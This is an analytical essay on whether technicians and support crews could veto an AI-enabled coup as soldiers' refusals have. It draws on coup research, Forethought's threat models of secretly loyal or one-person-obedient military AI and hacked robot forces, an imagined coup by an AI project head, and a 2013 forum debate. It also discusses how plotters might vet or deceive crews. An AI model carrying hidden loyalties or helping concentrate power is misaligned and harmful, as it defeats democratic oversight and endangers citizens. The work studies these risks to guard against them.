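# Whether Technicians and Support Crews Could Block an AI-Enabled Coup as Soldiers Can

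## What a coup needs from other people, and what counts as a veto

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a group inside or close to the state, by force or the threat of it. The planners are usually few, so they need some soldiers to carry out their orders and many more not to get in the way. Some coups have failed because soldiers refused to cooperate. Autonomous weapons could weaken that check because they can pick and attack targets without anyone pulling a trigger. But they may still need people to repair, fuel, arm and supply them, and those people might be able to refuse in the soldiers' place.

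Scholars who count coups define them narrowly. After reviewing fourteen earlier lists in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the chief executive. The definition does not require any deaths. It excludes the revolt of Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations as a mutiny, because they never challenged the prime minister, and the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 as a foreign invasion. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. When Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their data, they gave themselves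 a week to code the outcome.

Writers on AI and coups use the word "coup" more broadly. They include cases where a head of state illegally removes the checks on his own office (a "self-coup", which Powell and Thyne exclude) and cases where the executives of an AI company use its systems against the government. The broader definition suits autonomous weapons better, because a president or a supplier may have more direct control over them than any general.

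### Why plotters have needed soldiers

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explained how military coups work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers dread a bloodbath among their countrymen, so each of them wants to be on the winning side, and which side wins depends on what all the others do. An officer may detest the government and still arrest a mutineer because he expects his colleagues to do the same. Once he believes that the army has gone over to the plotters, the same reasoning makes him obey them. Both situations are stable, and the plotters must shift everyone's expectations from one to the other before the officers can confer.

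This is why plotters try to seize the radio station. They broadcast a claim modest enough to be believable, such as that the senior generals support them or that the old government has fallen, and it becomes more credible with each hour that nobody publicly objects. Some plotters call the top commanders into a room, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

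It also explains how a minority can win. A tenth of an army can win if the other nine tenths do nothing, whereas a third will lose to two thirds who know they are united. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of a book by Erica De Bruin, opens with the extreme case, in which plotters who have coordinated widely enough beforehand move no troops and just announce that they are in charge.

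Coup attempts tend to collapse when others oppose them. According to Powell and Thyne, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he could not win support throughout the military. In a more recent attempt in Benin, rebel soldiers held the television station and a base near Cotonou airport. Nigerian jets attacked them at President Patrice Talon's request, according to the defence magazine ADF, and the West African bloc ECOWAS sent soldiers from four countries.

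### The argument that military AI removes the need

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that military AI could end this dependence. They note that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing the soldiers with machines would remove that protection, and a single person could then carry out a coup with no human supporters.

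They describe four routes to a coup. A military could build its systems to obey one person, such as the head of state, even when his orders are illegal. A developer could build systems that are secretly loyal to him and later pass the military's tests. Somebody with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could hack and take over a robot force. Or a small group could use AI to design and manufacture its own weapons in secret.

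None of this requires a fully automated army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. The examples in its footnote are smaller than a battalion: 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, and 150 who overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon. Marshall, in *Coups d’Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, also lists the Dahomey coup as a success. Gabon is a bad example because M'ba was back in office about two days later, so the coup failed under the seven-day rule. Forethought also dates it to 1963, but it took place in February 1964. These cases show that very few people can seize a president, but whether they keep power depends on everyone else.

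The forces that stand by during a coup might also be machines. Davidson told AXRP that it would be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. That default would help the plotter as hesitation among human soldiers used to, even though it sounds like a cautious way to program a weapon.

The claim that a plotter would need no human help depends on an assumption, which Forethought states at the start, that AI can do physical as well as cognitive work and controls robots that can fully replace manual labourers as well as soldiers. The plotter would then not need human technicians, because robots would also service the machines. Forethought concedes that this needs significant technological progress. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run today and might cost less than $1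 once production scales up. But armies need not automate fighting and maintenance at the same time.

### A weapon that fires itself but cannot refuel itself

Lethal autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack targets without a human decision. Operational autonomy is a force's ability to keep running without human labour, including for repair and resupply.

A drone that can fly to a district, pick out a vehicle and fire on it without human approval has lethal autonomy. But if technicians have to fuel and arm it, it doesn't have operational autonomy. If they stopped working, it could keep flying and firing only until it used up the fuel and ammunition it already carried. A force could also have operational autonomy without lethal autonomy, if robots refueled and reloaded its aircraft but a human officer had to approve every shot.

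The technicians in the example are part of the support crews, the people who maintain, fuel, arm, move, connect and supply a force but do not use its weapons. The people who connect it include the engineers who keep data links and servers running. A networked drone fleet may need these engineers as much as it needs fuel. Militaries usually call maintenance, supply and transport together "sustainment."

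Operational autonomy also depends on how long a force has to operate. Almost any force can run for an hour without people, but none can run forever. A fleet that can run for two days without people has little operational autonomy for a war, but plenty for a coup that ends by the next morning.

Three of Forethought's four routes (obedience to one leader, hidden loyalty and hacking) involve taking over forces a state already operates, along with any human crews those forces still have. The fourth, a secret build-out, assumes automated factories and involves no such crews from the start. On the first three routes, there could be a period of unknown length when plotters no longer need soldiers but still need mechanics. Whether the mechanics would have any real power then is disputed.

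### When a refusal amounts to a veto

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (published online in 2009), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required to change the status quo. A collective actor, such as a parliament, agrees by majority rule. In the United States, a new law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of each chamber can overrule the president's objection.

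Some veto players get their position from a constitution. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* explains that others gain it through the political process, as parties do when they join a governing coalition and can then veto policy. Support crews could only be veto players of this informal kind, because no constitution gives an aircraft mechanic a say in who governs. Any say he has comes from the fact that the aircraft can't fly without him.

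The concept of a veto needs some adjusting to fit a mechanic. His superiors give him orders instead of asking for his agreement, and he agrees by carrying on with his job. A veto may also take more than a majority. Half the members of a parliament can block a bill, but if a workforce has more people than a coup needs, nearly all of them may have to refuse. Suppose that a base employs 100 technicians and that any 20 of them could keep enough drones flying for a coup. Blocking the coup would then take 81 refusals, not 51.

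With that adjustment, Tsebelis's definition yields five conditions. A group of workers can block a coup only if all of them hold.

1. The work is necessary. Plotters who can win by announcement alone do not need anyone's fuel, and neither do plotters whose robots service one another.
2. Stopping the work bites in time. A walkout that grounds the fleet next week does nothing about drones that are already fuelled and armed tonight.
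3. Enough members are willing to refuse. "Enough" depends on how few workers the plotters can manage with, as at the base with 100 technicians.
4. The workers know what is happening and can act together. A soldier with orders to surround parliament can see what he is taking part in, while a technician with orders to load aircraft before dawn may take it for an exercise. Commanders can widen that gap through compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person knows only their own part and not its purpose.
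5. The plotters cannot replace the workers or force them to work. This corresponds to the two-thirds override in Congress: if the plotters can get the work done some other way, a refusal no longer blocks anything.

A veto requires all five conditions to hold at once, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The conditions are surely not independent (people who can talk to one another are also more likely to find the nerve to refuse), so the figure is only an illustration. Soldiers on a city street come much closer to meeting all five, which is a large part of why their refusals have mattered.

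A refusal might also help block a coup without grounding any aircraft. If Singh is right that coups depend on expectations, then every undecided officer who hears that the ground crews have walked out will learn that the outcome is still open. But the news would not change how drones behave if they have instructions to stay out of constitutional disputes, so the more of the army that is automated, the more a refusal has to work by stopping the machines.

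### Seizing power and keeping it

Stopping a coup as it happens is different from making the country ungovernable afterwards. Davidson gave AXRP the example of a military coup in Ghana. The rest of society did not prevent it, but discontent with how the country was run became so widespread that the soldiers ended up handing over to a more democratic government. Once a coup has succeeded, the new regime is the status quo in Tsebelis's terms, so workers who strike against it are trying to bring about a change, whereas on the day of the coup they could have refused one.

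Time strengthens some of the five conditions and weakens others. On the night of the coup, the plotters have almost no chance of finding and training new technicians, but they may not need any, because the fuel is already in the tanks. Six months later, stocks have run down and the technicians' work matters a great deal, but the regime has had time to recruit, conscript or train replacements. A strike has its best chance between those times, if the regime's supplies run out before the replacements are ready.

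Forethought expects rulers to win the longer contest because of AI. Replacing human workers with AI could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and a ruler could eventually discard even the people who had helped him to power. This again assumes that AI can do physical work. A regime whose machines could kill autonomously but do no other work would still need the cooperation of its mechanics, electricians and dockers, much as the soldiers in Ghana needed everyone else's.

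Some seizures of power are so gradual that there is no particular day on which anyone could block them. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the checks on the head of state disappeared over years and observers can only say roughly when democracy ended. He imagines a president with a loyal robot army who never shows more force than he needs. The drones clear a protest, probably without shooting everyone, and the president ignores his opponents a little more openly each time. The technician who services those drones may be willing to refuse to take part in a coup, but on any given day he is only doing a routine inspection.

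## The claim that support crews hold a veto, and the replies to it

Armed drones still need people to fuel, arm, repair and move them. Some argue that this gives support crews a veto, and that refusing would be easier for them than for soldiers.

A technician can refuse to support a coup just by leaving a task undone. He doesn't need a weapon, and he doesn't have to capture a building or win over a regiment. A soldier who turns against a coup may have to point his rifle at other soldiers, who may shoot first.

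A technician's refusal can also pass for delay or error. Even in peacetime, pumps fail, batteries give bad readings, and stores run out of parts. An officer who doesn't know the machine can't tell an invented fault from a real one, and if he arrests the whole crew on suspicion, he loses the labour he needs. The workers' ability to organize therefore matters less, because ten technicians who each work slowly on their own can keep as many drones on the ground as ten who planned it together.

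However, a technician who protects himself by hiding his refusal will struggle to influence the rest of the army. An open walkout can sway undecided officers, but if a pump seems to have broken, they won't know that anyone refused.

### Veblen's engineers

The economist Thorstein Veblen made a general version of this argument about industry in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). He wrote that modern industry is a set of interlocking mechanical processes, and that no part works properly unless the rest does. In his view, only engineers and other technical experts, whom he called the "General Staff" of industry, understand these processes well enough to run them. He thought that without their constant attention the equipment would be "just so much junk".

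In Veblen's account, the owners have fallen so far behind the technology that they can no longer judge the experts' work. They distrust the experts but can't do without them. An officer in charge of a drone base could easily end up in the same position, and his ignorance would let a mechanic disguise a refusal as a breakdown.

Veblen wrote that industry could still run tolerably well through a good deal of disruption, though large strikes suggested that this might not last. In industry or at an air base, interdependence lets a few workers stop everything only if there are no spares, no stocks and no other way to do the job.

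In the last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen applied the argument to war in passing, remarking that warfare had become largely a matter of technology, both in the fighting and in the "still more urgent" work of support and supply. The chapter was about technicians taking over industry, and he thought the owners had nothing to fear for the time being. A takeover would need several thousand trained people, scattered across the country and across different industries, to agree on a plan, and the technicians had never tried anything of the kind. They felt "something more than a hired-man's loyalty" to the existing order. The public saw them as over-specialized cranks who needed businessmen to supervise them, and the technicians more or less agreed.

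The difficulty of organizing matters less for a veto than for a takeover, because a technician who wants to stop a coup doesn't have to run anything. Veblen's engineers would have had to run the country's industry immediately after taking over, so they needed surveys of resources, staffing plans and the help of economists.

The effect of technicians' loyalty depends on who the plotters are. If a general moves against an elected government, technicians loyal to the existing order have a reason to refuse his orders, and the habit of obedience that Veblen described would work against him. If a president moves against the courts and the legislature, he is still the commander-in-chief and his orders arrive through the usual channels, so the same habit would help him.

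### The LessWrong exchange of 2013

People were already arguing about the maintenance crews of killer robots in 2013. *Near-Term Risk*, a post that year on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, summarized a TED talk in which the novelist Daniel Suarez warned that drones with lethal autonomy would let a small number of people concentrate a great deal of power. The post added that human soldiers, unlike drones, can revolt. It argued that American soldiers would never follow a murderous tyrant overnight, but that a tyrant with enough combat drones could attack without risking a mutiny.

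One commenter objected that the plotters might need fewer people than before, but "not that small" a number, because somebody would still have to handle logistics, maintenance and programming. The commenter guessed that drones might triple the chance of such an attack, from 0.1% to 0.3%, so even this sceptic seems to have thought that support crews would replace only part of the protection that soldiers gave.

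The same commenter doubted that soldiers' ability to refuse mattered much, since commanders mostly don't want to do the things their soldiers would refuse to do. That is probably true of most commanders most of the time, but a veto matters only when commanders do want those things.

Another participant estimated how many people a tyrant would need, assuming that a robot army would take as many programmers as Microsoft employed (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing employed (171,700). That total is 0.22% of the 120,022,084 Americans fit for military service. The participant didn't know how many people maintenance and logistics would take, and so doubled the figure to 0.44%, or about 1 person in 200. Finding that many looked easy to the participant, who remembered the rate of sociopathy as about 1 person in 20.

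A critic objected to the denominator, arguing that most people who are fit to serve aren't soldiers and that the actual armed forces numbered "a few million", so 5% would be a better estimate. Even 5% looks low. If "a few million" means three million, the workers at the two companies equal 9% of the armed forces, and the doubled figure equals 18%. The participant replied that the comparison was with everyone who might take up arms against the robots, and kept the original number.

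The whole pool of potential soldiers is the relevant denominator for a war between the robots and the population, and the size of the existing army is the relevant one for asking how many fewer people a plotter now has to persuade. Neither is much use for judging a veto, which depends on how many of the technicians at the bases the plotter relies on would have to refuse before he ran short. The numerator is worse, because nearly everyone in it builds the weapons and has finished the job by the time of the coup, so they have nothing left to withhold. The maintenance and logistics workers could still withhold their work, but their number is the one that the participant made up by doubling.

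Another commenter saw no chance that 1.5 million people would volunteer to build the tyrant a robot army, that he could pay them, or that he could keep it secret. (The 1.5 million is 1 in 200 of all Americans. On the original base it would have been about 600,000.) The best point in the thread was the reply that nobody has to volunteer. A country would build its robot army as countries build any army, with ordinary workers who think they are defending it, and one person could take control of it afterwards. A technician's willingness to service drones for a legitimate government is weak evidence of what he will do on the day of the coup, but it means he is already at his post.

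The participant who made the estimate gave another answer to the objection about maintenance, arguing that once the killer robots exist, their owner can use them to coerce the people who service them. The critic asked how, since a commander can't expect technicians to activate the drones on their own base so that the drones can shoot them. The commander might threaten them with drones from the next base, but the critic said this would start a civil war inside his own armed forces. The critic also asked why such a threat would work better with drones than with rifles.

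The participant's most serious reply was that coercion can begin small. A few loyal people operate a few drones and use them to force a larger group to operate more, and that group's drones force a still larger group. Or the tyrant moves gradually, in steps too small to provoke a revolt, while people comply because they don't realize how many others disagree. The critic pointed out that rifles would allow all of this too, and asked why they had not already produced oppressive societies. That is a poor retort, since plenty of dictatorships have relied on rifles. The participant answered that robots could change the ratio of people to firepower. If ten people with drones can control a thousand, a plotter needs only ten willing helpers to begin. The thread then turned to whether a drone needs more support staff than a fighter jet, which depended on whether one counts people per aircraft or per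 hour in the air.

The civil war objection is strong against threats to a whole base. To carry out such a threat, the plotter has to ask technicians at a loyal base to arm drones against their colleagues, and nobody there can then believe it is an exercise. The objection is much weaker against a threat to one mechanic, because a single guard, human or robotic, can make that threat without help from another base.

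The participants also disagreed about how much human work such weapons would require. One thought that autonomous drones would be very expensive, and that producing them would therefore take "the labor of thousands". Another replied that hobbyists had already built autonomous paintball guns on small budgets. The first participant also thought that factories would eventually produce drones faster than an army can replace soldiers, as factories in the Second World War replaced aircraft more easily than air forces replaced pilots. This matters for the veto because drones that are cheap enough to throw away don't get repaired, so a plotter with a warehouse full of them would need people to load and launch them but could do without most of the mechanics.

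One commenter predicted in 2013 that the US Air Force would take humans out of the decisions on an individual aircraft's flights in about 2045, and out of a whole squadron, including its maintenance and command, in about 2065. Dates that old deserve little weight, and Forethought reported in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years. But the order is plausible whatever the dates, because an aircraft can fly itself long before a machine can do everything the ground crew does. A technicians' veto could exist only in the gap between the two, which the commenter expected to last twenty years.

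### Drone armies without soldiers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that soldiers' power to refuse will disappear and that nothing will replace it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that autocrats today can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. He also worries that democratic governments might get around the safeguards against turning the army on their own people, because AI tools need so few operators. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

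Amodei has repeated the warning in public. Business Today (2026), an Indian magazine, reported his view that soldiers can question unlawful commands, but that a very small group or even a single leader might control ten million autonomous drones. In remarks broadcast by the Boston radio station WBUR (2026), he described an army of drones or robots with no human soldiers to decide "who to target, who to shoot at". He also said that current AI systems are nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

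The people in these examples are the ones who aim and fire. An army without soldiers may still need other people's cooperation, and at the scale Amodei has in mind, it could need many of them. If one technician could look after 1,000 drones, ten million drones would need 10,000 technicians. A leader who depended on them would be in a much weaker position than one who depended on nobody.

But a plotter doesn't need ten million drones if a small force is enough, as it was in some past coups. At the same ratio, a force of 10,000 drones would need ten technicians, and a president could choose them himself. So the argument from scale holds only if the coup has to be big. It would have to be big if rival forces fought back or if the plotter had to control every city at once, but not if most of the army didn't intervene.

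Amodei expects AI far more capable than today's to speed up the design and manufacture of drones as well as to fly them. By then the technicians may already be gone, as they are in the future that Forethought assumes. Forethought's report describes an imaginary coup by the head of a national AI project launched by the American government in 2030. Over several generations of AI systems, he secretly makes the military's drones, tanks and communication networks loyal to himself. Eventually he orders combat robots to surround the White House while the generals watch helplessly. The story doesn't mention who charged the robots that morning. If people did, they probably didn't know about the coup, and they would have had to find out within hours to make any difference.

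Forethought also says that full automation will take time. Until it is complete, the strength of a technicians' veto depends on which jobs are automated last.

### Six replies to the claim

People who doubt the veto can accept that drones need servicing and still deny that the crews who service them have any power. They have six main replies, and in each they deny that one of the conditions for a veto is met.

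| Reply | Condition that it denies |
|---|---|
| Technicians are few. | Enough of them are willing to refuse. |
| They work far from the violence. | Enough of them are willing to refuse. |
| They are less to blame than soldiers who fire on crowds. | Enough of them are willing to refuse. |
| Each of them knows only his own part of the work. | They know what is happening and can act together. |
| Others can do their jobs. | The plotters can neither replace them nor force them to work. |
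| Machines will maintain the machines. | Their work is necessary. |

A small workforce is easier to select than an army. A president could interview thirty technicians, pay them well and house them on the base with their families. He could also look for the unusual people who would agree to take part. If only 1 technician in 20 would knowingly help with a coup, a plotter who needs 20 helpers can find them among 400 candidates, provided that he can tell who they are. In an army of half a million, the same proportion would leave him with 475,000 soldiers he couldn't count on. This part of the LessWrong estimate is sound. A plotter who needs so few people can fill every post with willing helpers even if most people would refuse.

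Distance makes technicians less likely to refuse, even when nobody has hand-picked them. A soldier at a barricade sees the people he might have to shoot, and they can shout at him, plead with him or turn out to be his neighbours. A technician sees a drone leave the hangar and return hours later with fewer missiles, but he never meets the protesters, so they can't win him over.

The reply about blame is separate from the reply about distance, and either can hold without the other. A mechanic might watch the killing live on television and still feel that the guilt belongs to the man who gave the order. An analyst who draws up the list of targets from a thousand miles away does not have that excuse. The mechanic can excuse himself because of moral distance, meaning how far his own act seems removed from the harm it makes possible. He filled a tank, and the deaths followed only after a chain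 of other people's decisions and perhaps a final one by a machine.

This reply overstates the contrast with soldiers. Few soldiers in a coup have to fire on a crowd. Most guard a crossroads or stay in barracks and wait to see who wins, and a soldier who blocks a road to parliament may feel no guiltier than a technician who arms a drone. If technicians are less likely than these soldiers to refuse, the reason may be what they can see more than how guilty they feel.

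Plotters can also keep technicians from learning what they are part of. On LessWrong, the participant who had estimated the workforce imagined a government that builds robots just short of lethal autonomy, tells its workers that the robots are for something else, and has a very small team make the last changes. The participant wrote that "the key question" might be how many employees would have to know the true purpose. If ground crews on an ordinary base don't usually learn what a flight is for, an order to arm forty drones by dawn would look routine to them, and plotters wouldn't need a cover story.

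Technicians who work out the truth still have to find one another. Amodei expects that a powerful AI could read through the conversations of millions of people, spot "pockets of disloyalty" and let a government stamp them out before they grow. Such a system could easily monitor a base with a few hundred staff. Reading conversations would do less against technicians who slow down separately and say nothing. To catch them, the plotter would need an AI that understands the aircraft well enough to recognize a fake fault, and he might well have one before he has a robot that can change an engine. Technicians with an AI supervisor couldn't rely on the ignorance of those above them, as Veblen's engineers could.

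A plotter could replace technicians who refuse with contractors, retired technicians or crews from another base. AI widens the pool, since software with information about the aircraft could guide an untrained conscript through at least the simpler jobs, such as refuelling and swapping batteries. This wouldn't require any advance in robotics, because people would still do the physical work. The plotter would depend less on particular technicians, because their knowledge would be less scarce.

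The sixth reply is the most complete, because if machines do all the servicing, technicians' opinions don't matter. Robots could repair one another, as doctors treat other doctors, so the need to service these machines doesn't guarantee humans a role. Veblen's picture of industry suggests a better objection. Repair robots need spare parts, which come from factories that need power, transport and materials, and a regime would have to automate all of this to do without people. But a plotter who only needs to get through one week can stockpile spare parts beforehand.

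None of the six replies is about timing. But a strike will fail if the drones already hold enough fuel and ammunition for the coup, even when the workforce is large, well informed, united and impossible to replace.

### Where the replies pull against each other

A plotter would want all six replies to be true, but some steps he could take to strengthen one would weaken another.

A smaller crew is easier for a plotter to vet, but each vetting mistake is more likely to stop him. At the base described earlier, he needs any 20 of the 100 technicians, so it takes 81 refusals to stop him. If he distrusts most of them and keeps only the 20 he trusts most, he falls short if even one refuses or gets sick. If he keeps 25, it takes six refusals. Each spare technician lets him withstand one more refusal but is also one more person he has to vet.

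The same thing happens when machines take over part of the work. If robots refuel and reload the drones but people still repair the robots, the base employs fewer people and depends more on each of them. The remaining workers are also likely to have the rarest skills, because machines can usually do the easy jobs first. Until automation is complete, it can make a plotter more vulnerable to a refusal by a few specialists than he was to one by a large crew of mechanics.

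It is hard to keep a small crew from learning what its work is for. To hide a job's purpose by splitting it into tasks that reveal nothing separately, plotters need enough people to divide the tasks among. If three technicians do all the fuelling, arming and launching, they will notice that the drones have live weapons and a flight plan for the capital.

It is also hard to pick people for a coup without telling them about it. If a plotter asks a technician to help and the technician refuses, the plotter has created a witness. He could instead rely on party membership, family ties or what a surveillance system finds in private messages, but someone who votes for the president hasn't agreed to help him abolish elections. A plotter who relies on such indirect signs will select some people who would refuse, and in a small crew a few of them may be enough to stop the coup.

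In any case, plotters can't keep a coup secret from the ground crews once they announce it to the army. After the first broadcast, every technician with a phone has a good idea of what their earlier work was for. The plotters must then rely on the fuel and ammunition left in the drones or find crews who will continue now that they know. Plotters who threaten the crews reveal the coup even sooner, since a mechanic who finds an armed guard beside him will guess that this isn't a drill.

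Whether a technician can ease his conscience by saying "somebody else would have done it" depends partly on how replaceable he is. The excuse is true for a fuel truck driver but not for the only engineer on the base who can restore the data link. If technicians really are hard to replace, each of them is more directly involved in the harm than the reply about blame implies, though he may not see it that way.

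A technician who works far from the crowd may be less likely than a soldier to refuse, because he sees nothing that would push him to. But refusing may also be easier for him. He is far from the soldiers who might shoot a man for refusing at a barricade, and he can refuse by reporting a fault.

Until machines can do everything, these conflicts leave a plotter with two workable approaches. He can use a large workforce of replaceable people who don't know what their work is for, but then he needs to win soon after they find out. Or he can use a small crew who know the plan and have agreed to it, but then he needs almost none of them to change their minds.

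## Why soldiers' refusals have decided coups and uprisings

Whether technicians could take over soldiers' power to stop a coup depends on where that power came from. A soldier's refusal can have three effects. It removes force that a plotter or ruler was counting on. It can also add that force to the other side, if the soldier turns his weapon on whoever gave the order. And it changes other units' guess about who will win, once they hear of it.

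A technician can produce the first effect by leaving a drone on the ground, but not the second, because support crews don't control the weapons they service. He can produce the third only if other people find out what he has done. How much weaker this makes him than a soldier depends on which effects have decided coups.

### Battles, elections or coordination games

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which Davidson's account of coups draws on, compares three theories. The first, which Edward Luttwak used in his handbook *Coup D'État*, treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins, so a refusal matters because it deprives one side of firepower. The second treats a coup as an election among officers that the more popular side wins, so a refusal counts as a vote against the side giving the orders. Singh rejects both and argues that coups are coordination games, in which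 "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). On this theory, a refusal matters mostly because soldiers who hear about it may expect others to refuse and so refuse too.

Singh models the officers' choice as a standard game called the battle of the sexes, as the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The players want different outcomes, but both would rather end up on the same side than clash. Suppose an officer values a united army under the government at 2, a united army under the plotters at 1, and a fight inside the army at 0. If he thinks his colleagues will back the plotters with probability p, his expected value is 2(1 − p) from standing by the government and p from joining the coup. He joins once p is above two thirds, even though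 he would prefer the government to survive. If news of a refusal then lowers his estimate from 70% to 60%, he goes back to the government, though his opinion of each side has not changed.

Singh's qualitative evidence comes mostly from interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana. According to historian Danny Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They said self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers had pushed them towards the likely winner. But officers looking back on a coup have reasons to play down their politics, which weakens their testimony as evidence.

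Singh also compiled a list of known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that it contains 471 attempts, 238 of them successful. Singh sorted the attempts by whether their leaders came from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units) or the bottom (enlisted men, noncommissioned officers and junior officers up to captain). He found that the higher the leaders' rank, the more likely a coup was to succeed.

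Albrecht and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own list of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, but they divided the leaders by political position instead of rank. They counted Gamal Abdel Nasser as an outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup as a colonel, and as an insider in 1954, when he belonged to the ruling junta. Insiders succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (about 146 of 191) and outsiders in 29% (about 83 of 286).

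This pattern fits Singh's theory. If coups were battles, colonels should do well because they command the fighting units. Generals have the advantage of being believed when they claim the army is behind them. But in a review, Sutton (2016) objected that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. He also noted that Singh's statistics rely on only two correlates of success, the leaders' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Albrecht and colleagues' figures can't settle the matter because they group most colonels with lieutenants.

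On either interpretation, insiders failed in nearly a quarter of their attempts, so support at the top of an army doesn't guarantee that the rest will follow. The success rates don't show how many of these failures were due to refusals. They also leave out coups that would-be plotters dropped because they expected their soldiers to refuse. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) uses an economic model in which plotters act only when their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is weak evidence about the regimes they attack. If that is right, a list of attempts misses much of the effect of soldiers' power to refuse.

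### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters who moved against Gorbachev in August 1991 had the support of all the high-level officers, according to The Strategy Bridge. Singh argues that they also had much more power than their opponents around Boris Yeltsin. They should therefore have won if the theory that coups are battles were correct.

Orbach summarizes Singh's explanation of why they didn't. Neither side could silence the other, and Yeltsin's side was better at handling the media. It ran what Orbach calls an extensive campaign of misinformation, portraying the plotters as decrepit, elderly generals without support, whose officers and soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. The public, the army and the politicians came to believe this, and the plotters also lost confidence and began to hesitate. They cancelled a planned attack on the parliament at the last moment because they were almost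 certain that their troops would not obey. The coup collapsed shortly afterwards.

The troops never had to choose whether to storm the building, so nobody can know what they would have done. The plotters gave up because they expected the troops to refuse. Reports of desertions, accurate or not, hurt the plot more than the actual loss of men did.

Doubt about whether technicians will obey could help them block a coup in the same way, but only if plotters worry about it in advance. A general who has spent his career wondering whether infantrymen will fire on a crowd may never have considered whether the fuel crews will turn up. Rumours of desertion would also have to be about the support crews rather than the drones, and people might believe a rumour that the crews had stopped loading them.

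The Moscow case is consistent with the theory that coups are elections. If the soldiers did dislike the coup, the plotters had correctly guessed how they would vote, and Yeltsin's campaign only helped the plotters see this. Singh's theory depends on the weaker claim that soldiers who were indifferent, or even mildly in favour, would also have held back once they believed everyone else was doing so.

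### Loyalty, weapons and crowds

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology and civilians. He also criticizes Singh's choice of cases. Seven of the eight detailed cases are from Ghana, and Singh's list starts in 1950, which excludes the coups of the 1930s and 1940s that Orbach has studied.

In July 1944, German officers tried to overthrow Hitler. Both they and their opponents assumed that ordinary soldiers would not follow their officers against Hitler if he was alive. While his fate was still unclear, the conspirators swayed many officers by assuring them that the whole army had joined the plot. But they failed to take the radio stations, and when Joseph Goebbels announced on air that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters deserted.

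This fits Singh's theory more easily than Orbach suggests. An officer in the game above who valued the government's survival at 9 instead of 2 would join a coup only if he were more than 90% sure his colleagues would join. Ideology can therefore greatly change how much persuasion each officer needs. The German case also shows that soldiers who refuse to join a coup protect whoever is in power, as they did Hitler in 1944.

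In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers in a revolt, assassinated political and military leaders, and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. During the first hours, their sympathizers among the senior officers had the advantage, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals didn't act. By the third and fourth days, the army as a whole had turned on the plotters, and their own soldiers deserted. On Orbach's account, the emperor's order had already decided the outcome, so the desertions resulted from the defeat more than they caused it.

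Soldiers can stop a coup by confronting and arresting the plotters, as mid-level officers loyal to the government did in Ghana in 1967. According to Singh, the plotters had come close to succeeding because they controlled the broadcasts and left senior officers too unsure to oppose them. Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh counts this case as support for his argument, because the officers' loyalty prevailed over the plotters' control of information. A ground crew could have left the plotters without transport, but it would have had trouble arresting them.

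In 2016, Turkey's coup plotters followed Singh's advice by occupying a major television station and broadcasting to the nation, but they still lost. President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, the opposition parties denounced the coup, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer hope to create the impression of victory with a single broadcast. This change might help technicians, since news of a walkout could now spread even if plotters held a television station.

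### Soldiers in uprisings

In an uprising, a ruler needs soldiers to confront crowds, often for much longer than a coup lasts. The best-known figures on how often uprisings succeed come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of them aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or win secession. The study counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

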